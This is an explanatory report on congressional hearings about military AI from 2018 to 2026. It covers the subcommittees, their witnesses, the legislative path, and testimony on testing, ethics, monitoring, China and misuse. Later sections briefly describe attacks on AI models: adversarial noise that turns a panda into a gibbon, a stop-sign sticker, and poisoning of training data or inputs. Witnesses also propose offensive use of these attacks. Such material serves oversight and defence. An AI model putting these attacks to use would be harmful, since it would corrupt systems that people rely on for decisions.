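# Hearings on military AI before the technology subcommittees of the US House and Senate Armed Services Committees, 2018–2026

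## The subcommittees, their witnesses and the path from hearing to law

The US House and Senate Armed Services Committees oversee the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025). They also write the yearly defense authorization act, or NDAA, which sets military policy and authorizes military spending. Since 2018, three of their subcommittees, one in the House and two in the Senate, have held public hearings on military AI. They have asked officials, researchers and company executives whether the systems work, what risks they carry, and how much a machine may decide when the military uses force.

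### The three panels

Only the House subcommittee has a written mandate that names AI. The House Armed Services Committee's *Rules of the Committee on Armed Services* (2026) give it jurisdiction over Pentagon policy, programs and accounts for artificial intelligence, cyber operations, information technology, and science and technology, and over policy on buying software and on the electromagnetic spectrum.

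The House subcommittee has changed its name three times since 2018, when it was the Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities. In 2019 it became the Subcommittee on Intelligence and Emerging Threats and Capabilities. In 2021 the committee split it in two, as the Potomac Officers Club's *HASC Sets Up New Subcommittees to Focus on Cybersecurity, Intelligence, Special Ops* reported. One new subcommittee took intelligence and special operations. The other became Cyber, Innovative Technologies, and Information Systems, and since 2023 it has been called Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation (CITI). Its mandate has changed less. The 2021–22 text, set out in the House Armed Services Committee's *Cyber, Innovative Technologies, and Information Systems*, already included AI. The main responsibility it has lost since then is information operations, which now belongs to the intelligence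 subcommittee.

Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, has chaired the House technology subcommittee since 2025. Jim Langevin chaired it in 2021–22 and Mike Gallagher from 2023. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, is its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. The full committee keeps exclusive jurisdiction over ongoing military operations. The subcommittee can therefore examine targeting software, but an inquiry into how commanders used it in a particular campaign falls to the full committee.

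In the Senate, the Armed Services Committee's Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and its Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities have both held hearings on AI. John McCain, then the committee's chairman, created the cyber panel in January 2017 after reports of Russian election hacking. It took over responsibility for US Cyber Command from the emerging-threats panel, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Senate Armed Services details role of new cybersecurity subcommittee*. The committee's *Subcommittees*, a list from the 2023–24 Congress, doesn't mention AI in either panel's entry. It assigns cyber forces and the Pentagon's chief information officers to the cyber panel, and science and technology, special operations, intelligence and the under secretary for research and engineering to the emerging-threats panel. According to POPVOX's *Armed Services*, the cyber panel's leaders in 2026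 are Republican chair Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Democrat Jacky Rosen of Nevada, and the emerging-threats panel's are Republican chair Joni Ernst of Iowa and Democrat Elissa Slotkin of Michigan.

Democrats will take over the chairs of both committees and all three panels in January 2027. They gained nine Senate seats in November 2026 and won at least 259 of the 435 House seats, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Midterm Elections Augur Oversight Shift* (2026). Adam Smith of Washington will chair the House committee and Jack Reed of Rhode Island the Senate one. Bacon and Ernst had both decided not to run again. Khanna, Rosen and Slotkin are the obvious successors as panel chairs, though their party doesn't have to choose them. The Senate Armed Services Committee announced its last set of subcommittee leaders on January 24, 2025, so the new ones may not be announced for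 a while.

Smith has promised more public testimony from senior officials. He also proposed reviving a subcommittee on oversight and investigations in the House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *Smith Statement on HASC Democrats' Priorities for the 120th Congress* (2026). His list of topics includes contracts with private companies but not AI. A revived panel could investigate AI suppliers through those contracts without waiting for the technology subcommittee.

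### The offices and the policy under discussion

The testimony often mentions three Pentagon bodies. The oldest is Project Maven, formally the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, which the Pentagon set up in 2017. Intelligence analysts were then spending 16-hour days searching drone footage for small anomalies, and the project applied computer vision to the job. It grew into the Maven Smart System, targeting and command software that every combatant command now uses.

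In 2018 the Pentagon founded the Joint AI Center (JAIC), its first central AI office, to extend AI work across the armed services. In 2022 the Pentagon merged the JAIC with several data and software offices into the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), whose head at first reported to the deputy secretary of defense.

The CDAO has since moved down a level and now reports to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the department's chief technology officer. Michael told the House panel in May 2026 that the office came under him in the fall of 2025 (Rev, *Military Innovation Hearing*). A wider reorganization early in 2026 placed it beside the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology. The official charged with fielding AI quickly therefore also supervises the division that promotes its responsible use. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace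 with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a Government Accountability Office finding that this division had filled three of its ten authorized posts in February 2026. The CDAO's move also gives the Senate's emerging-threats panel, which oversees the under secretary, the stronger claim to oversee the office.

Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive does not ban such weapons, but their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review many of them before development and again before fielding. Senator Mark Kelly pointed out in his office's release *In SASC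 Hearing, Kelly Presses on AI-Enabled Drone Strikes and Human Oversight* that the quoted phrase does not necessarily require a person to be involved when the system selects a target. Because the directive is department policy, not statute, the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

### How a hearing works

The chair picks the subject and invites the witnesses. House rules entitle the minority to call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing, and the two sides usually agree on the list beforehand. They have less to negotiate when the witnesses are officials, since a hearing on the Pentagon's AI programs more or less requires the head of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The House committee and its subcommittees can also vote to subpoena a witness.

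House witnesses must file a written statement 48 hours before a hearing and then summarize it aloud. The written version is often fuller. At the House hearing of May 14, 2026, Bacon asked Michael to wrap up his opening because floor votes were coming. Documents such as *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), by CDAO head Cameron Stanley, can preserve details that a hurried summary omits. The Pentagon and the White House budget office clear officials' statements in advance, so their statements give the department's position and seldom include the witness's own doubts.

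Members then question the witnesses. Each House member has five minutes, including the time witnesses take to answer. Members present at the start go in order of seniority, and those who come later go in order of arrival. The panel needs only two members present to take testimony.

Each member has only five minutes, and members have other business to raise. On May 14 Khanna spent his turn on Michael's former shares in xAI, an AI company with a Pentagon contract. Members from Minnesota, New York and Virginia spoke in favor of Defense Innovation Unit hubs in their states, and a member from Colorado asked about secure facilities in his district. All of this is legitimate oversight or ordinary representation, but it leaves less time for questions such as how the CDAO tests a model.

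Members can send witnesses further questions in writing after the hearing, and the answers go into the printed record, often months later. These "questions for the record" can be more useful than the live exchange because the witness has to give an answer that staff have checked.

Some answers never become public. A House panel can close a hearing by a recorded vote if open testimony would endanger national security, and the committee does not publish the transcript. Classified briefings are less formal, and Slotkin mentioned one on the AI race with China in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026). When Kelly asked in open session whether AI was helping to choose targets in Iran, Major General Steven Marks offered a classified briefing instead. The public therefore cannot tell whether a question left unanswered in a transcript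 was answered elsewhere.

Posture hearings and single-subject hearings produce different kinds of testimony. At an annual posture hearing, officials defend their programs and budget request, and AI shares the time with everything else in their portfolio. The May 2026 hearing also covered cheap missiles and nuclear propulsion in space. A single-subject hearing can spend all its time on one problem and more often includes outside witnesses. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *To receive testimony on harnessing artificial intelligence cyber capabilities* (2025) lists two company executives and a researcher as witnesses, and no officials.

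At the first public hearing where any of the three witnesses had testified before the committee, Khanna said that even one such conversation a year "seems inadequate to keeping up with the pace and breadth of technological ..." (*Ranking Member Khanna Opening Remarks*, 2026).

### The hearings, 2018–2026

The main public hearings on AI before the three panels were these. AI also came up at budget hearings with broader subjects.

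| Date | Panel | Subject | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec. 11, 2018 | House technology | The Pentagon's AI structure, investments and applications | Lisa Porter (research and engineering), Dana Deasy (chief information officer) |
| Mar. 12, 2019 | Senate emerging threats | AI initiatives in the Pentagon | Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan (JAIC), Peter Highnam (DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency), Michael Brown (Defense Innovation Unit) |
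| Sept. 17, 2020 | House technology | Interim work of the National Security Commission on AI | Eric Schmidt, Robert Work and fellow commissioners |
| Mar. 12, 2021 | House technology, with a House Oversight subcommittee | The commission's final recommendations | Schmidt, Work and fellow commissioners |
| Mar. 9, 2023 | House technology | AI, information technology and security | John Sherman (chief information officer), Craig Martell (CDAO) |
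| Apr. 19, 2023 | Senate cyber | AI and machine learning in Pentagon operations | Jason Matheny (RAND, a research institute), Shyam Sankar (Palantir), Josh Lospinoso (Shift5) |
| July 18, 2023 | House technology | AI on the battlefield | Alexandr Wang (Scale AI), Klon Kitchen (American Enterprise Institute), Haniyeh Mahmoudian (DataRobot) |
| Mar. 25, 2025 | Senate cyber | AI cyber capabilities | Dan Tadross (Scale AI), David Ferris (Cohere), Jim Mitre (RAND) |
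| May 2025 | House technology | The Pentagon's AI posture | Pentagon officials |
| May 14, 2026 | House technology | Science, technology and innovation posture | Emil Michael (chief technology officer), Owen West (Defense Innovation Unit), Cameron Stanley (CDAO) |
| May 19, 2026 | Senate emerging threats | Science and technology priorities for fiscal 2027 | Michael, Chris Manning (Army), Dave Tremper (Navy), Janet Wolfson (Air Force) |

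Officials and outside witnesses testified on different days, so when a company executive or researcher criticized the Pentagon's methods, no official had to respond on the spot. Members then had to raise the criticism with officials at a later hearing.

The two hearings of May 2026 appear to be the latest by these panels. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, which cannot draft legislation, later held a hearing on military AI and human rights, as its *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* records. The witnesses came from human rights groups and research institutions.

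### From hearing to law

The yearly defense bill starts from the president's budget request and draft provisions from the Pentagon. In the House, each subcommittee prepares its own part, called the subcommittee mark. The technology subcommittee's mark for fiscal 2026, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 3838*, has a summary, about seventy pages of bill language, and a separate section of "directive report language". Bacon then presented the text to the full committee, and a recording of the session is on Dailymotion.

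The full committee combines the marks with its chair's own proposals, votes on amendments, and sends the bill with a written report to the House floor, where more amendments follow. Meanwhile, the Senate committee writes its own bill, largely in closed sessions. Negotiators from the two committees merge the versions, in recent years mostly through informal talks. Both chambers must then pass the same text before the president signs it. A provision can be dropped or weakened at any of these stages, for example by changing "shall" to "may".

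Tracing a provision's history requires comparing the bills' texts, because the bill that becomes law may have a different number from the ones the committees worked on. For fiscal 2026, the House committee worked on H.R. 3838 and the Senate committee on S. 2296, but the president signed S. 1071 in December 2025.

Only the signed text is binding law. Report language is a committee's instruction to the Pentagon, typically to deliver a briefing or a study by a set date. It has no legal force, but officials usually comply because the same committee will write next year's bill. For example, the House committee's fiscal 2027 bill would direct the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 to cover mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This would be an order if it stayed in the signed act, but closer to a strong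 request if negotiators moved it into their explanatory statement.

The best evidence that a hearing shaped a provision would be a committee report that cites the testimony, or a sponsor who names the hearing when explaining the text. A distinctive proposal that appears first in a witness's statement and then in the bill is nearly as good, provided no earlier draft or commission report contains it. It is weaker evidence if a member who asked about the issue at the hearing later sponsors the provision.

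A hearing's formal label does not show whether the hearing influenced the law. The Senate Armed Services Committee prints its yearly budget hearings as hearings on the authorization bill itself. *Senate Hearing 119-75, Part 8*, on cybersecurity, for example, carries the title of S. 2296. That shows only that the hearing was part of the bill's preparation. Pentagon proposals, company lobbying and classified briefings also feed into the bill, and any of them may have come first. Timing alone is equally weak evidence. In 2026 the emerging-threats panel heard Michael on May 19, and the committee's leaders announced on June 16 that they had filed their bill. Four weeks is enough time to add a clause, but staff had probably drafted much of the text before he testified.

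## What Pentagon AI officials said about testing and trust

In December 2018 Lisa Porter, the deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told the House technology subcommittee that the Pentagon had to assess the performance of military AI rigorously, with numerical measures tied to specific mission needs. Dana Deasy, the chief information officer, whose office was then setting up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), testified beside her. Three months later Michael Brown, director of the Defense Innovation Unit, cited Porter's standard to the Senate emerging-threats subcommittee and said his unit's partnership with the JAIC would make such rigorous assessment routine. His statement appears in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2021), the printed record of the hearing of March 12, 2019.

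An accuracy score means little unless it is tied to a mission. Software that finds nine out of ten trucks may be good enough to estimate traffic but useless for deciding which truck to strike.

### Testing before fielding

Brown gave an example of Porter's method. His unit was trying out commercial software that predicts which aircraft parts will fail. The unit first compared the software's predictions with historical maintenance records, part by part. Early results suggested that the Air Force could cut unscheduled maintenance by 28 percent across six subsystems of the E-3 radar plane, and by more than 32 percent across ten subsystems of the C-5 transport.

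Maintenance is about the easiest case for testing, because the records supply the right answers and no one is trying to fool the system. Peter Highnam, the deputy director of DARPA, showed the senators how AI can be deceived. He handed them two pictures that both look like a panda to a person. A layer of digital noise on the second had led a highly trained image classifier to label it, with high certainty, a gibbon. In another example, a small sticker on a stop sign made a classifier read it as a speed limit sign. A test on ordinary photographs would have missed both weaknesses. Highnam said such attacks took camouflage and deception "to a whole new level". He also said that AI still lacked an engineering discipline, and his written statement called its failure modes poorly understood.

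Senator Gary Peters of Michigan, the panel's ranking member, then asked the witnesses for their biggest ethical concerns about military AI. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had run Project Maven for two years before taking over the JAIC, said in part that Maven had not fielded a single algorithm without a "rigorous and disciplined" process of test and evaluation, "as brittle as those algorithms are". He didn't say what the process measured, what score an algorithm needed, or whether any had failed, and no senator asked.

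Shanahan complicated that assurance when Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico asked how Congress should measure the JAIC. He said the first version of an algorithm is not supposed to be transformative. Operators try it, say that it isn't good enough and describe what they need, and developers improve the next version. This is a normal way to build software, but it means that passing Maven's tests showed only that an algorithm was fit to try, not that it did its job well. Analysts who knew they had an early version could allow for that, but a commander several steps removed from the software might not.

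In December 2018 Shanahan's own center, the JAIC, had hired RAND, an independent research institute, to help assess the department's position on AI. RAND's report, *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), found that the methods then available for testing AI were nowhere close to ensuring its performance and safety, particularly in safety-critical systems. On RAND's account, even the best methods Maven's testers had couldn't support much confidence, though the testers may well have been careful.

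The CDAO first appeared before Congress at the House panel's hearing on May 18, 2022, where testing came up mostly as something to buy. Representative Scott Franklin of Florida asked about five new contracting arrangements for AI. Margie Palmieri, the CDAO's deputy head, said that one of them made it simpler to buy test and evaluation services and that small businesses made up about half its vendors, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Information Technology, Digital Developments, and Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Another let companies try their products on government data and get feedback. Palmieri didn't say who had to use the arrangements, or what would happen to a system that did badly in testing.

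On March 9, 2023, the House panel's chairman, Mike Gallagher, asked Craig Martell, the CDAO's first permanent head, for the fairest way to measure his office's success. Martell, who had led machine learning teams at Lyft and Dropbox, said he wanted to measure outcomes rather than effort, but admitted he didn't yet know how to do so at every level. In the exchange, printed in the House Armed Services Committee's *Defense in a Digital Era* (2024), he suggested measuring how quickly a new capability reaches its users and becomes useful to them. He also proposed measuring how many decisions were based on data, partly by counting the dashboards used in senior meetings.

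These are measures of speed and uptake. Generals may like a dashboard that gives them wrong information, a problem Porter's standard was meant to address. Martell's written answers after the hearing came closer to her standard. For fiscal 2024, his office wanted about $44 million for a series of experiments in which military users would try out software and data connections to see whether these helped them make decisions. No member asked in open session how the Pentagon tested an AI model, though members may have asked in the closed briefing that followed.

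### The ethics principles

At the time of the 2019 hearing, the Pentagon didn't yet have ethics principles for AI. Shanahan told Peters that the Defense Innovation Board, an outside advisory group, was spending a year drafting some and taking comments at open meetings. Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii asked in writing who in the department was responsible for the ethical use of AI. Shanahan named no specific person, replying that developers, trainers, leaders and end users would all share the responsibility and that the JAIC would play a central role in writing policy.

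The secretary of defense adopted five principles in February 2020. In 2022 Palmieri explained them to Representative Seth Moulton of Massachusetts:

- *Responsible*: people exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain answerable for what the AI does.
- *Equitable*: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias. Palmieri said "unintended consequences", which is vaguer and harder to test.
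- *Traceable*: auditors can find out how developers built the system.
- *Reliable*: each system has well-defined uses, and the department tests it for those uses throughout its life.
- *Governable*: operators can switch off a system that doesn't behave as intended.

The fourth principle bears most directly on whether a commander should rely on a system. It requires testing to continue after delivery and limits any assurance to tested uses. For example, a model that reliably identifies ships in satellite images would still need testing before a commander could rely on it to identify trucks in drone video.

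Moulton asked whether America's adversaries follow the same standards. When Palmieri said that not all of them do, Moulton argued that China and Russia would gain a massive advantage from unconstrained AI weapons. He proposed an international agreement, which he compared to the Geneva Convention, and Palmieri mentioned an existing partnership of 16 nations. The worry is serious, but Moulton argued as if ethics were only a handicap. At least two of the principles, traceability and reliability, are also ordinary engineering requirements, and a military that ignores them is likely to field weapons that fail in ways it can't explain.

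Palmieri promised a strategy for putting the principles into practice. It was then in its final weeks of review, and the Pentagon published it in June 2022. Nobody asked about it in the open session of the next House hearing on these offices, in March 2023.

The principles came up again on May 8, 2025, when Representative Eugene Vindman of Virginia asked how the Pentagon balanced the speed of AI-assisted decisions with its obligations under the law of war. Douglas Matty, by then head of the CDAO, described a responsible AI framework with legal, ethical, technical and policy safeguards, along with cooperation through a 16-nation council, apparently the group that Palmieri had mentioned. This account comes from Nimitz Tech's *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence Posture of the Department of Defense* (2025), a newsletter summary of the hearing. In the summary, Matty does not explain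 how any of these safeguards would stop or slow a bad decision, though he may have been more specific at the hearing itself. Ro Khanna had said in his opening remarks that he looked forward to hearing how the CDAO guided ethical AI, but he used his questions to ask about MIT and cuts to university research funding.

In 2022 the acting CDAO head, John Sherman, told the House panel that responsible AI had its own unit. The Government Accountability Office found that by February 2026 most posts in the division that promotes responsible AI were vacant.

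### Data and staff

Officials were much more forthcoming about data. Shanahan told Hirono that in the JAIC's first maintenance project, on H-60 helicopters, some records had critical entries that were missing, incorrect or not detailed enough. The services also recorded the same things differently. He promised common standards and better data management across the department.

Four years later Martell named data quality as his first priority. He told Gallagher that the Pentagon should label its own training data, for example by identifying the objects in an image, rather than leave the job to contractors as it then did. The labels matter for testing as well as training because a model's answers are scored against them. If a company writes the labels, builds the model and reports the score, the military has little independent basis for believing the result.

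At the same hearing, Representative Morgan Luttrell of Texas, a former Navy SEAL, asked how the department would clean its data in time to be useful to troops. Martell said the Pentagon would have to act on dirty data until it got things right. He summed up his rule for the meantime as "no new bad", meaning that new systems and contracts would have to meet a higher standard.

Moulton tested that commitment at the next House hearing, on March 22, 2024. He said that on many missions F-35 fighters collected data that the military then threw away for lack of storage, and he asked when this would stop. Martell agreed that it was a problem and promised an answer for the record. The House Armed Services Committee's *The Technology and AI Fight for 21st-Century Operations* (2025) prints a one-sentence answer in which Martell defers to the F-35 program's chief data officer. Moulton submitted the question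 again in writing and got the same sentence. The CDAO could set policy for the whole department, but it didn't run the programs that owned the data.

The JAIC had 30 people in March 2019, all on loan from other parts of the department, and expected to have more than 50 within five months. In May 2022, Palmieri said the CDAO had about 250 people, more than half with technical backgrounds. Much of that growth came from merging existing offices.

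In 2023 Khanna and four colleagues asked about recruiting or keeping technical staff, and Martell told Representative William Keating of Massachusetts that the department had defined ten new job categories for data and AI. His team had begun working out which parts of the Pentagon needed them. That December the Government Accountability Office reported, in *Actions Needed to Improve DOD's Workforce Management*, that the Pentagon still hadn't fully defined or identified its AI workforce. Until it did, it couldn't forecast how many people it needed, including testers.

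### After a model is delivered

At the March 2024 hearing, three weeks before he left the job, Martell said the government was behind industry in checking whether a model keeps working after delivery. Models "are shipped and we continue to believe", he told the panel. He volunteered this while answering a question from Representative Pat Fallon of Texas about "AI scaffolding", Martell's term for the shared services that his office offered to other AI developers in the Pentagon.

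Developers train a model on past data, and it does well while conditions resemble that data. In war, conditions change quickly. An enemy may repaint its vehicles, move them at night or start using decoys, and a model trained before the fighting gradually gets worse, possibly with no visible sign to its users. Someone has to keep comparing the model's output with what turns out to be true, notice the decline, and retrain the model or withdraw it. Martell wanted contracts to require this monitoring and models to arrive with the means to do it. He said his office had thought a lot about the problem but needed to act on it faster.

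Martell's admission looks bad given the department's earlier promises. In 2019 Shanahan had told senators in writing that testing would include "dynamic feedback loops" on how deployed models performed. Since 2020 the reliability principle had called for testing throughout a system's life. Martell was describing the department's general practice, and some programs probably did monitor their models. But he was the official best placed to know, and he volunteered a failure of his own office.

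Representative Matt Gaetz of Florida brought up an experiment in which ChatGPT had advised a simulated commander in a war game built on *StarCraft II*. Martell said that checking a generative model's output takes great mental effort. He was comfortable with experts using these tools to do familiar work better, but uneasy about novices using them to replace experts, because novices can't easily spot plausible errors. Gaetz replied that he had used one chatbot, Claude, to check another's false statements. This can catch some mistakes, but two models trained on much of the same text may make the same ones.

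Martell told Representative Richard McCormick of Georgia that companies' marketing claimed more than the science supported. To help buyers, his generative AI task force was building a maturity scale like the one for self-driving cars, on which firms had claimed Level 5, full autonomy, for products that were really at Level 3. He also called the claim that AI would reason for people "way-overhyped." That part of his testimony is dated because models have improved so much since then. His practical advice holds up better. He recommended judging a model separately for each use, with good data and a measure that shows when it has stopped working.

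Martell said that monitoring would be the most important task he would give his successor, Radha Plumb. Plumb had left by the May 2025 hearing, and Nimitz Tech's summary of it includes no question about monitoring. According to the summary, Matty told Representative Jeff Crank of Colorado that the Pentagon wanted AI that could operate at the front while cut off from central systems. Monitoring is hardest there, since a disconnected model can't easily report its results or receive a correction. The CDAO has had four permanent heads since June 2022, and the person who made a promise about testing has seldom been the one testifying when members could have followed up on it.

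Twenty days after Matty testified, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. The office oversees trials of major systems under realistic conditions and reports to Congress as well as to the secretary, which gives it an independence the CDAO lacks. The May 2025 hearing preceded the cuts, and the three subcommittees held none of their main AI hearings in the following year, so members had no such public occasion to ask how the cuts affected AI testing until May 2026.

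### What Congress wrote into law

Congress passed its first major provision on these offices before any of this testimony. Section 238 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019, signed in August 2018, required the secretary of defense to name a senior official within a year to coordinate AI work. It also defined AI in five overlapping parts, which include systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, systems that learn from data, and systems that solve problems requiring humanlike perception or planning. This breadth helps a coordinator who wants to find every project, but it is less useful to a tester because software that forecasts maintenance and an autonomous aircraft both fit the definition and need very different trials.

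Shanahan told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the JAIC had used wording from section 238 to frame its role. Coordinating the Pentagon's AI projects took longer. By one count, 511 projects had AI as their primary focus in fiscal 2018, and Shanahan couldn't yet say whether they served a common purpose. The services were supposed to clear with the JAIC any AI project costing more than $15 million a year, but when Heinrich asked whether they were doing so, Shanahan said the system wasn't fully in place.

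Section 232 of the act for fiscal 2021 moved the JAIC out from under the chief information officer and had it report to the deputy secretary of defense. The National Security Commission on AI had recommended that it report directly to the secretary, so the idea can be traced more clearly to the commission than to officials' testimony. Section 808 of the same act let the JAIC make its own purchases. In 2022, Palmieri thanked the House panel for that authority, which the CDAO had inherited but still had to give Congress a plan for using. The CDAO also reported to the deputy secretary, as the JAIC had, until August 2025.

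Section 1533 of the act for fiscal 2026 comes closest to addressing the question Porter raised in 2018. It requires a Pentagon-wide team to develop a common framework for assessing AI models, including their performance, security and ethical use. The provision fits the problem Martell described, but that is weak evidence that he prompted it. The Pentagon must create the team by June 1, 2026, complete the framework by June 1, 2027, and assess major AI systems by January 2028. Even if it meets these deadlines, commanders will be using many of those systems for another year before the assessments are finished. The head of the CDAO, who is responsible for spreading AI through the military, leads the team and will therefore also oversee the assessment of whether it works.

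## What outside experts and companies said about AI risk

On March 12, 2021, the House technology subcommittee and a House Oversight subcommittee jointly heard four members of the National Security Commission on AI. Congress had created the commission in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019, and its final report ran to 751 pages. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The danger the commissioners stressed most was that the United States would adopt AI too slowly.

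### The commission's case for speed

Work told the members that the armed forces could lose their technical advantage within a decade unless they adopted AI faster. Schmidt thought the United States was slightly ahead of China and could lose that lead within a few years. The commission wanted the military to be "AI-ready" by 2025, with the foundations for using AI throughout the force.

*Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the House Armed Services Committee's printed record of the hearing, contains the commission's main proposals. The commissioners wanted a technology council at the White House and a Pentagon steering committee on emerging technology. They asked for $8 billion a year for the Pentagon's AI research by 2025, and for enough domestic chipmaking to stay two generations ahead of China. They also proposed military careers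 in software and AI, and a civilian Digital Service Academy whose graduates would have to work for the government for five years.

Testing hardly came up. Commissioner Mignon Clyburn wanted junior leaders to learn when to trust a machine's output. Work said that commanders would adopt AI quickly once demonstrations had convinced them to trust it, but nobody asked what a demonstration would have to show. Work also acknowledged that with machine learning "sometimes we won't know exactly why" an algorithm acted as it did.

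When Ro Khanna asked about autonomous weapons and how people would keep control of military decisions, Work cited Directive 3000.09 and said a human would always make decisions over human life. That goes further than the directive, which does not require a person to choose each target. The commission's narrower proposal was for the United States to declare that no machine would ever have authority to order a preemptive nuclear strike, and to seek the same promise from its rivals.

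Members objected to particular proposals but did not dispute the main argument. Glenn Grothman of Wisconsin wanted AI to shrink the federal workforce and asked for targets. Chrissy Houlahan of Pennsylvania asked whether expanding existing officer-training programs would be cheaper than a new academy. The commissioners estimated that the academy would cost $40 million to start, and it would need up to seven years to graduate its first class. Virginia Foxx of North Carolina attacked the power of big technology companies, and Schmidt told her he still owned a large amount of stock in Alphabet, Google's parent. Peter Welch of Vermont raised perhaps the hardest problem, which was that moving money from older weapons to AI would threaten jobs in many members' districts. Work said the report did not address that specifically.

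### China and the argument against a pause

Two years later the Senate cyber subcommittee considered the opposite worry, that AI was developing too fast. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, had published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter did not ask for a halt to all AI development. Its signatories argued that laboratories were racing to build systems that even their makers could not understand or reliably control. They wanted the laboratories to use the pause to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to pause.

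Mike Rounds, then the panel's ranking member, described the letter more broadly, as a call for "a pause in AI development". At the hearing on April 19, 2023, he said the greater risk was that competitors would leap ahead while the United States stood still. He asked three witnesses whether other countries would stop too. Their answers are in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The State of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications* (2023).

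- Jason Matheny, the president of RAND and a former member of the commission, said it would be close to impossible to negotiate an international pause that anyone could verify. He also doubted that democracies would use the time well. He preferred to slow China through export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.
- Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, asked what would be different in "five months and 29 days", apart from the advantage given away. China already required generative models to reflect socialist values, he said, and those models might become the world's standard.
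- Josh Lospinoso, the head of the security company Shift5, said that adversaries would keep going. The United States would fall behind in cybersecurity and military uses, and would lose its influence over the rules.

Matheny's point about verification is the strongest of these, but it applies mainly to an international agreement. The letter first called for a voluntary stop by laboratories, and the leading ones were mostly American. Nobody on the panel defended the letter. Its call for safety rules was an answer to Sankar, though six months may well have been too short to write and test them.

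When Senator Eric Schmitt of Missouri asked Matheny what kept him up at night, Matheny said the best argument for a pause was that American laboratories needed to improve their security before adversaries stole their models. This is a serious problem for Rounds's case, because a country that builds a better model but fails to protect it also helps its rival. Technical problems then interrupted the hearing, and when it resumed, the chairman, Joe Manchin, asked about data.

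How much the United States would lose from a pause also depended on how close China was. On July 18, 2023, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told the House technology subcommittee that China would spend about three times as much on AI that year as the US government. He estimated that the Chinese military spent 1 to 2 percent of its budget on AI, and the Pentagon 0.1 to 0.2 percent. But Wang and Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also saw an American advantage in large language models, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2024). Wang expected China to hold back on these models because they are hard to censor. If they were right, a short pause would have used up part of the American lead, a smaller loss than the one Rounds feared.

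The US lead looked smaller by March 25, 2025, when Rounds, now chairman of the Senate panel, cited the Chinese model DeepSeek as a warning. Dan Tadross of Scale AI told him that China led on data, had caught up on algorithms and trailed only on computing power. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), Tadross says that China spent at least $1.2 billion on labeling data in 2024, while the US government spent less than $100 million. His figures may be right, but he was telling Congress that the country lagged in a service that makes up a large part of Scale AI's business, and neither senator present asked where the numbers came from.

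### Attacks, theft and misuse

Competition with China took up much of all four hearings. Attacks on the models themselves got less attention, although witnesses raised them early. In 2021 Commissioner Gilman Louie warned that adversaries would feed machines false information to make them do the wrong thing. Lospinoso told senators in 2023 that an attacker can poison a model by altering its training data or can alter its inputs, as in the stop-sign trick that Highnam had described in 2019. Lospinoso compared AI to the early internet, whose builders thought about security only after they had made it useful, and he wanted the Pentagon to fix such weaknesses before fielding AI widely.

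Matheny and Lospinoso also wanted the United States to learn to use these attacks against other countries' models. Senator Gary Peters summed this up by saying that a good offense is the best defense. No senator asked how the Pentagon would know if someone had poisoned one of its own models.

Matheny had the most detailed program against theft and misuse. He asked for the following:

- Companies would have to report large computing clusters, training runs and models under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president emergency powers over industry.
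- Pentagon contracts would require cloud providers to check the identity of anyone training a large model, including customers outside the government.
- Pentagon contracts would also require AI developers to protect their models from theft.
- A licensing system would stop companies from freely releasing models above a certain size and capability.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to require reports on the largest models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

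The witnesses disagreed about whether a government can keep a capable model from spreading. Matheny's licensing plan depends on this being possible, at least for the most powerful models. Lospinoso thought that guarding models would only delay their spread, since the knowledge would get out, and that the lasting advantage was military data. Wang's testimony three months later supported Lospinoso. The United Arab Emirates had already released a large language model, Falcon 40B, for anyone to download. Representative Andy Kim of New Jersey spent most of his five minutes on the spread of models and asked whether the world needed a treaty. Haniyeh Mahmoudian, an AI ethicist at the software company DataRobot, favored working with allies but did not say what a treaty would contain.

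Members asked about cyberattacks. Kitchen had warned that generative AI would help attackers write and automate malicious code, and Representative Pat Fallon asked him whether ransomware attacks would increase sharply. Kitchen thought the war in Ukraine had limited them because Russia was using the criminal groups behind them for its own attacks. He expected a surge when the war slowed.

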